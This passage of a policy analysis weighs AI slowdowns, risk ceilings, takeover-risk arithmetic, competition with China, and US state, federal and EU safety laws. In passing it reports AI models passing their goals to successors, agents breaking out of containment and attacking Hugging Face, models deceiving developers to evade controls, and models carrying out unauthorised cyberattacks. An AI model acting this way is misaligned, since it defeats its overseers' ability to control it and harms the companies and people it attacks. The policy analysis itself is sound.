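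The AI Futures Project likes the risk ceiling best, provided that competent assessors run it. Minimum shares add most of their delay early, while AI is still fairly weak, but a ceiling slows developers most when the danger is greatest. It also rewards precautions other than delay, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to pass its goals on to its successor. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check shares of computing power more objectively.

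The group illustrates the ceiling with its own estimates. It judges that developers at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Under the ceiling, it puts that chance at about 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

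Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the 75 percent is far above the 5 percent median in the survey of AI researchers. One percent a month is also not strict by ordinary standards, since American aviation rules allow only a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

### How danger adds up over time

To compare a fast path with a slow one, we need the hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

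P = 1 − e^−H

A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Three companies at 1 percent a month each would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, each company would have to average less than 0.6 percent a month to keep the combined risk within 40 percent.

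Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates two sources of hazard in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it grows with every month the model runs. Step hazard comes from building a more capable model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, not how long they take. Gan compares them to the dangers of mountaineering, which come from each day at high altitude and from each stretch of the climb.

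Suppose operating the models adds 0.01 of hazard a month, and advancing to a much more capable model adds 0.2 in total. If the advance takes 10 months, the total hazard H is 0.3 and the risk is 26 percent. If it takes 20 months, H is 0.4 and the risk is 33 percent, so delay alone increases the risk. The slower path is safer only if safety research removes more than a quarter of that path's hazard. If research removes half, the risk falls to 18 percent.

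*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Its "time of perils" argument favours speed because richer societies can spend more on safety. The paper adds that stopping progress would not make people safe, because some dangerous technology already exists, and that faster progress brings protective technology sooner.

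Their conclusion depends on how danger changes with speed. If doubling the speed of development quadruples the monthly step hazard, developers face four times the hazard for half as long, so the total doubles. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepting that faster growth adds to the danger of new technology in such a case. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that hurrying through a dangerous period may be a mistake if its peak danger is very high, as it might be with AI.

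The argument also concerns technology as a whole, and in an earlier draft Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe an acceleration that does not favor any sector. A government could slow frontier AI while letting work on vaccines and AI safety continue at full speed, and it would then keep much of the protection that growth brings. Their argument is therefore much stronger against general stagnation than against a short slowdown in one technology.

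### How productive is safety research?

In Gan's model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit is 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up. The developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

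Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan bases a benchmark on the AI Futures Project's judgment that risk could fall from 75 to 40 percent. Under this benchmark, a month of research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

He then works out when the two promises are incompatible:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times.
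2. Even with all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months at the benchmark, so the research takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.
4. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the benchmark (17.2 ÷ 30), it takes longer than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

Under Gan's main policy, developers use all their computing power for safety research for a year, then follow their original path exactly a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the benchmark. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

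At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure is based on benchmark productivity. Full speed would be even more dangerous if research were less productive, so the comparison understates how much the policy reduces the risk.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and get no services for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that long without revenue, and a hospital that relied on the models would have to manage without them. If research is as productive as in the benchmark, a gentler policy with 7.5 months of pure safety research also leaves an 8 percent risk. It reduces the value of services by 4.1 percent over five years, and by about half in the first two years.

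If safety research achieves nothing, some kinds of slowdown increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares of computing power then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points because the lag prolongs the period when models are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points because the developer's computing power keeps growing, so the developer later gets through the dangerous levels faster. But the reduction assumes that rushing after a pause does not make each step more dangerous.

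If research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling lengthens the delay, because developers have to wait until they can comply. In one version of Gan's ceiling, the delay grows from 12 months at the benchmark to 25 months if research is half as productive, which could give a rival time to take the lead. A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

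These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates of the real risk. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the 57 and 69 percent thresholds stay the same, but a slowdown can remove far less danger. Gan's most useful result is that evidence about how productive safety research is would make a slowdown much easier to judge. If regulators could show that a month of research reliably makes later models safer, they could promise more safety with less delay.

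### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. From about month 16, another month at the usual level of safety research adds more danger than it removes. A later pause can be better if more capable models make safety research more productive. For example, if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learned early goes out of date, the best time for a year's pause is month 9.

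In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favors a late pause. He expects a burst of progress on safety once researchers can study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly, then wait a few months to a few years before releasing it widely. Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause proposal rests on the same idea, that researchers learn little about dangerous AI from harmless models.

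A late pause has two weaknesses. First, three-quarters of the danger in Gan's full-speed scenario comes in the last three months, when keeping a powerful model running is hazardous. Second, somebody has to recognise the right moment and act on it. The AI Futures Project warns that a government may change its mind, or that people may not agree that AI has reached the threshold until it has passed more dangerous ones. It therefore recommends trying out moderate measures now, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research.

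### People who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so a delay would mean that some people it could have saved would die. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, building superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 percent.

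Those limits apply to a choice between now and never. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay depends on the initial risk and on how fast safety work reduces it. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results, for people who value all future years of life equally:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5 percent initial risk | 20 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
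| A tenth | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

This model overstates the deaths from short delays. It assumes everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, but the actual rate is about 1 in 130 (62 million deaths among 8.3 billion people). With that rate, the 8-month delay becomes about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But if the initial risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth a year, the best choice in the model is still no delay.

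Bostrom also counts only people who already exist. Including future generations makes extinction a much greater loss than a late cure. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but thought this perspective might be part of a more plausible view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, takes Bostrom to be arguing for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers what is rational for humanity. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of even a few percent could make sense.

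A simpler calculation avoids the 1,400-year lifespans. If AI would eventually prevent all deaths, a year's delay loses 0.75 percent of the world's population. To save more lives than it loses, the delay must lower the chance that AI kills everyone by at least 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, 0.075 points is enough. Gan's main policy easily meets both thresholds because it lowers the chance by at least 67 points. If AI would prevent all deaths and the initial risk is 5 percent, a year's delay has to remove about 15 percent of that risk. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, even removing all of it would not be enough.

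Delay also postpones economic growth, but the loss would be smaller if developers used the time to serve more customers with existing models, as IFP suggests. IFP also points out that even under a slowdown, AI could improve much faster than it does today if automated research would otherwise have made progress faster still.

### Losing the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States in AI but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. An American slowdown would therefore also slow China, and the United States could speed up again if China came close.

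This is the group's own estimate, and it depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If Chinese developers can keep up their pace without American models, the lead would last only 4 to 8 months, which is too short for Gan's year of safety research. Racing does not guarantee a lead either, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, and China might steal a dangerous model soon after they built it. A slowdown that gave these companies time to improve security could leave them further ahead than racing would.

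IFP recommends extending the lead through tighter controls on chips and copying, but those controls make it harder to persuade China to cooperate. According to the AI Futures Project, an international agreement could delay AI development by years or even decades. But it would also leave much computing power unused, and developers could use all of it to make sudden progress if the agreement collapsed. Bostrom warns that some countries might cheat, and that an exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects.

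*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the danger rises. With enough companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This supports rules that bind every company at once. The model also implies that mergers can sometimes reduce the danger, but they would concentrate power.

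Countries may behave in the same way. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China both acknowledge the danger but are accelerating AI development because each fears the other will move first.

People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description. Suppose China continues whatever happens, and the United States faces these chances:

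| | American win | Chinese win | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 20 percent | 70 percent | 10 percent |
| United States races | 70 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent |

Racing raises the chance of an American win by 50 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10. It is the better choice only if the difference in value between a Chinese win and a catastrophe is less than five times the difference between an American win and a Chinese one. Someone who thinks China would use AI to dominate the world permanently may accept that gamble, but someone who thinks second place would mean only lower profits and less influence should refuse it, even if China races.

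### What each side has to believe

Someone who supports a one-year American slowdown has to believe four things:

- The danger is large enough for its reduction to outweigh a year of lost cures and growth.
- A year of safety research would reduce it substantially.
- Regulators can make companies use the time for that research.
- The lead over China is long enough, or China would slow down too.

An opponent of slowing down needs to reject only one of these beliefs, but doing so does not always justify developing AI as fast as possible. If the danger is very high and safety research cannot reduce it, the sensible conclusion is to stop. In Bostrom's basic model, for example, people should never build superintelligence if the risk is 99 percent and nothing reduces it. An opponent who cites competition from China has to believe that Chinese developers would keep going without new American models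 to copy, and that their lead would be worse than the danger a slowdown removes.

Supporters of the July letter need to believe much less, only that a slowdown may become necessary and that governments could not improvise one in time. Even someone who expects to oppose a slowdown could accept this case for preparing the tools, unless they think governments would use them too readily.

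## How strong a case each kind of safety rule needs

Most enacted AI safety laws require much less of developers than a slowdown would. A reporting duty is easier to justify than a ban, and the arguments for the two tend to fail because of different premises.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must:

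- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model
- send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds but allows only 72 hours for an incident report (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is still preparing. Its new AI office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce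 RAISE Act*, 2026).

These laws cost the state little. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that California's Justice Department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. It gives no figure for the companies' costs, though supporters told legislators that the duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. Suppose the supporters are wrong, and five developers each need 20 people to do the paperwork, at $500,000 a year per person. The developers would spend $100 million over two years, and the law would pass the break-even test if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 34 million.

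The weak premise is the fourth, that the measure would reduce the harm. In California, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, which for this law means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
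4. A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so the first three categories would not cover it. Only the fourth would have required OpenAI to report it, and the company's lawyers could have disputed whether the agents deceived anyone and how much the risk had risen. A law meant to give early warning of disasters may therefore not require companies to report some of the best warnings so far. Legislators could easily fix this by adding near misses to the list.

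Few people will see the reports. Both states exempt them from public records laws, although California will publish an annual anonymised summary from 2027. California officials may also share reports with legislators. The fines are also small. California's limit of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

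To support these laws, it is enough to believe that officials will sometimes learn something they otherwise would not, and will sometimes act on it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can believe both.

### Independent audits

Disclosure relies on companies to describe themselves accurately. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

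By then the companies may have voluntarily gone through several audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This makes the sixth premise, that no cheaper measure works as well, harder to defend. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and a company can drop a voluntary audit when it expects a bad result. Supporters of the Illinois law have to believe that at least one large developer would eventually do so.

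Audits may also check the wrong thing. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), includes annual audits much like those in Illinois. In a line-by-line review, also titled *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that such an audit tests whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A company that promises to test for biological dangers once a year would pass even if it released five models between tests. Common standards for the plans would solve this, but someone has to write them, and they would make the rule more burdensome.

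In early 2025, Romanosky and colleagues questioned American specialists, who put mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions among the least promising measures. The specialists preferred voluntary standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks. But they were judging partly on feasibility, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. Illinois passed its law about 18 months after they were questioned. Their answers give reason to doubt that mandatory audits are easy to introduce, but are weaker evidence that the audits would fail once introduced.

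Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies to examine, government staff might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry whose customers are the companies it judges.

### Powers to restrict a model

The European Union can do more than check paperwork. Its AI Act originally focused on uses of AI, which it sorts into tiers by risk (Fry 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure, to pass an assessment before they go on the market. Fry objects that regulators can't sort a harm into a tier if nobody can calculate its probability or size, as with AI catastrophe.

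Under separate rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

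Just before those powers began, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay may give some comfort to people who fear that governments never loosen rules. But it also leaves job applicants without some of the main protections of a law known for its strictness until at least December 2027.

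The Commission's first serious use of its new powers may concern the break-outs. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can restrict products sold in Europe but not the experiment that led to an attack on a company. The fourth premise of the case for its powers would then be weak for one of the most important dangers.

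The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July, would create a narrower power. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

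This duty would help against a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, but would do little about one that has copied itself elsewhere. Developers of open models might be unable to comply, because they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If Congress applied the duty to those copies, it would in effect forbid anyone to publish the weights of the most powerful models. Supporters should defend that ban as a separate policy, because it would take away tools that researchers and small companies use.

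### Testing before release

In June 2026, two leading developers asked for mandatory testing but disagreed about what should follow a bad result. OpenAI would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release, and if the evaluation ran late, the developer could release the model without penalty. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could worsen the other three.

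Khan objects that the tests in OpenAI's plan would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with every release. OpenAI can reply that an evaluator that cannot block a release still has some influence, because the developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it did about them. Few companies would want to explain why they had ignored a warning that later proved correct. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from lawsuits, though Khan notes that OpenAI leaves the details of liability to others.

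The power to block releases adds more when companies are less likely to follow advice. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Tests flag 8 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 of the 90 safe ones. If companies follow half of the warnings, 6 dangerous models reach the public. If the government blocks every flagged model, only 2 do. Blocking therefore stops 4 more dangerous models but also delays 5 more safe ones, which seems worthwhile.

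If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous and the tests were equally accurate, the government would hold back about 14 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stopped. This would still be worthwhile if the dangerous model could help someone kill thousands of people, but not if it could only help students cheat. This is a good reason to limit the government's power to hold back models to a few extreme dangers, as Amodei proposes. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

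The tests are the weakest part of the case. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in automating its own improvement, and that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk". The example assumed that tests catch 8 out of 10 dangerous models. If they caught only 2, blocking would prevent little, and the public might trust the approved models more than it should. So anyone who supports a power to block has to believe that the tests work reasonably well now, or that testers will improve them before the tests are badly needed.

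Congress has moved towards this position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
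| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability when models harm outsiders in unintended ways |

None of them is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but complain that most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would start only after 18 months. The prospects for legislation should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They are preparing bills on testing, liability and consumer protection, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump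 could still veto them.

### Licensing

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law because it requires approval. In practice, licensing differs from testing when the regulator is slow. If evaluators can examine 10 models a year and developers finish 15, the other 5 go on sale untested under OpenAI's plan but have to wait under a licensing law.

Licensing is therefore hardest to defend at the sixth premise, because a supporter has to explain why testing with a power to block is not enough. The best answer is that an unexamined model may be dangerous enough to justify making everyone wait for the regulator. This is much more convincing for a model far more capable than any before it than for a slightly better version of one that millions of people already use. A licensing law could let developers release minor updates without new approval, but someone would have to decide what counts as minor.

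Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If companies already wait for informal approval, a statute would add less delay than its opponents fear. It could also be fairer, because companies could hold officials to written criteria.

### Small companies, outdated thresholds and capture

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. In the earlier example, each developer spent $10 million a year on paperwork, which is 2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that brings in $20 billion. If legislators add tests and audits, established companies might come to welcome rules that their smaller rivals can barely afford.

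The usual reply is to exempt small developers. In California, developers that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold only have to publish a short report on each model and report incidents. Most start-ups never train a model that large, so they have no duties. SB 53's sponsor also noted that $10 million is modest compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that developers above the threshold spend on training.

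Khan is not fully convinced by exemptions in OpenAI's plan, because mandatory audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to join the frontier, which is when it becomes a serious competitor. How much this matters depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays for the tests. If the government paid, the advantage to large companies would mostly disappear.

Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It beat many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. One reason is that such models perform better when they use more computing power while answering, and a training threshold doesn't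 count that power. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models.

It is even hard to say what counts as training. Developers use one model to generate training data for the next, and they restart training runs that fail. If a law doesn't say whether to count the computing power used to generate that data or spent on failed runs, a company can choose the way of counting that keeps its model under the limit.

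Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models, for example by covering any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research. Such a rule is harder to evade and covers dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee stealing research secrets. But it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislators admitted in SB 53 that such companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. From 2027 a state department will review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

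Regulatory capture is a different problem. It occurs when companies gain enough influence over a regulator to make it serve their interests. OpenAI wants CAISI and developers to work out together how to measure AI's progress in improving itself. Officials need the developers' knowledge, but as Khan warns, a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Khan recommends the ordinary procedure for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, invites comments and gives its reasons.

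Companies can also influence which laws apply to them. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan fears that Congress would do the easy part first, cancelling state laws years before CAISI had working tests. This was a real possibility in September, when Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In exchange, the bill would have given developers a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in force.

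The record so far does not look like simple regulatory capture. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups opposed California's SB 53, although Anthropic's support for that law and those in New York and Illinois might suggest that the laws favour large developers. Capture is a greater danger with licensing, because a company that influences the licensing agency can keep a rival's model off the market. Under a reporting law, it could at most add to the rival's paperwork.

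### Stopping data centres

Some opponents of AI want to stop construction of the data centres it runs on. A video published with Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) covers New York governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction. Democrats in Congress are also considering rules for data centres.

People support these moratoriums for several reasons, including electricity prices, jobs and fear of catastrophe. The argument from electricity prices fails at the sixth premise, because governments can make AI companies pay for the increase in prices. Amodei says the companies should pay, and Anthropic has pledged to. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

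The jobs and catastrophe cases are weak at the fourth premise. If one state stops data centre construction, a company can build in another, and employers in the first state can still use AI that runs in the second. Existing data centres also keep operating. A moratorium applies equally to a data centre that would train a dangerous model and one that would help hospitals read scans. Anyone who expects it to reduce either harm has to believe that it would cover enough places to cause a real shortage of computing power, and that companies would respond by cutting back on the harmful uses first.

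A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than a local one. But it would still control frontier training only indirectly, even though regulators could restrict that training explicitly.

### Banning superintelligence

The most severe measure before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

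*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill's definitions cover existing systems. A list of warning signs could have this effect. Frontier models already write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026). If either ability counted as a precursor, the ban would apply to products that people use every day.

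Supporters could accept this and argue that today's models are already too dangerous. They would then have to justify losing everything those models do now, which is much harder than justifying a ban on something nobody has built. They could instead narrow the definitions, but a ban only on AI that has already surpassed human thinking might come too late to enforce. Any definition will have both problems to some degree. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even that ban would have to distinguish an AI system that improves its successor from one that helps a programmer find a mistake.

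The case for a ban needs all six premises in their strongest form. Its supporters have to believe that the danger is large, that neither testing nor licensing could contain it, that other countries would stop too or could not build superintelligence themselves, and that people would be better off forgoing any benefits superintelligence might bring. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and distrusts all safety tests may well believe the first two claims, but the other two don't follow from them.

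### Two reasons for one measure

People often defend a moratorium on AI development by saying both that it would save jobs and that it might save humanity. Even if neither reason is enough to justify a moratorium alone, the two together might seem to be.

Two reasons for a safety rule can sometimes justify it together even when neither is enough alone. Suppose a moratorium costs $100 billion, and its expected benefits are $60 billion from preventing job losses and $60 billion from preventing a catastrophe. Either benefit alone is smaller than the cost, but the moratorium provides both for the same $100 billion, so its expected net benefit is $20 billion.

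This works only if the same measure reduces both harms. If employers can keep replacing staff with existing models, the moratorium prevents no job losses, and its net benefit falls to minus $40 billion. In that case, the fear of job loss may be reasonable, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the moratorium.

| Expected value, in billions of dollars | Job losses prevented | Catastrophe prevented | Cost | Balance |
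|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium that reduces both harms | 60 | 60 | 100 | +20 |
| Moratorium that reduces only catastrophe | 0 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Wage insurance plus safety testing | 50 | 50 | 20 | +80 |

The last row raises a further problem for the moratorium, because two separate measures might do nearly as much good for a fifth of the cost. The combined case would then show that a moratorium is better than nothing but would still fail at the sixth premise. The figures are invented, and someone who thinks testing is useless would put a much lower number in that row.

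A measure can reduce one harm and increase the other. In the AI Futures Project's example of a pause, developers stop building new models and use all their computing power to serve customers. That might make the world safer, but it might also make existing AI cheaper and more plentiful, so employers could replace staff sooner. If the pause cost $100 billion, prevented $60 billion of expected harm from catastrophe and did an extra $20 billion of damage to workers, its balance would be minus $60 billion.

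Suppose there are two reasons for a moratorium, job loss and catastrophe. Each has a 30 percent chance of being correct, and either would be enough to make the moratorium worthwhile. If the reasons are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. But both depend partly on AI becoming much more capable soon, so they are not fully independent. If they are always right or wrong together, the chance stays at 30 percent. The expected benefits of the moratorium under each reason can still be added together, even when both reasons depend on the same assumption.

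Two reasons for regulating AI can also produce a political majority without producing a good law. Legislators who worry about jobs want to limit how employers use AI, while those who worry about catastrophe want to limit how developers build it. Both groups could vote for a compromise such as a moratorium on data centres in a few states, but employers would still replace staff and developers would train the next model elsewhere.
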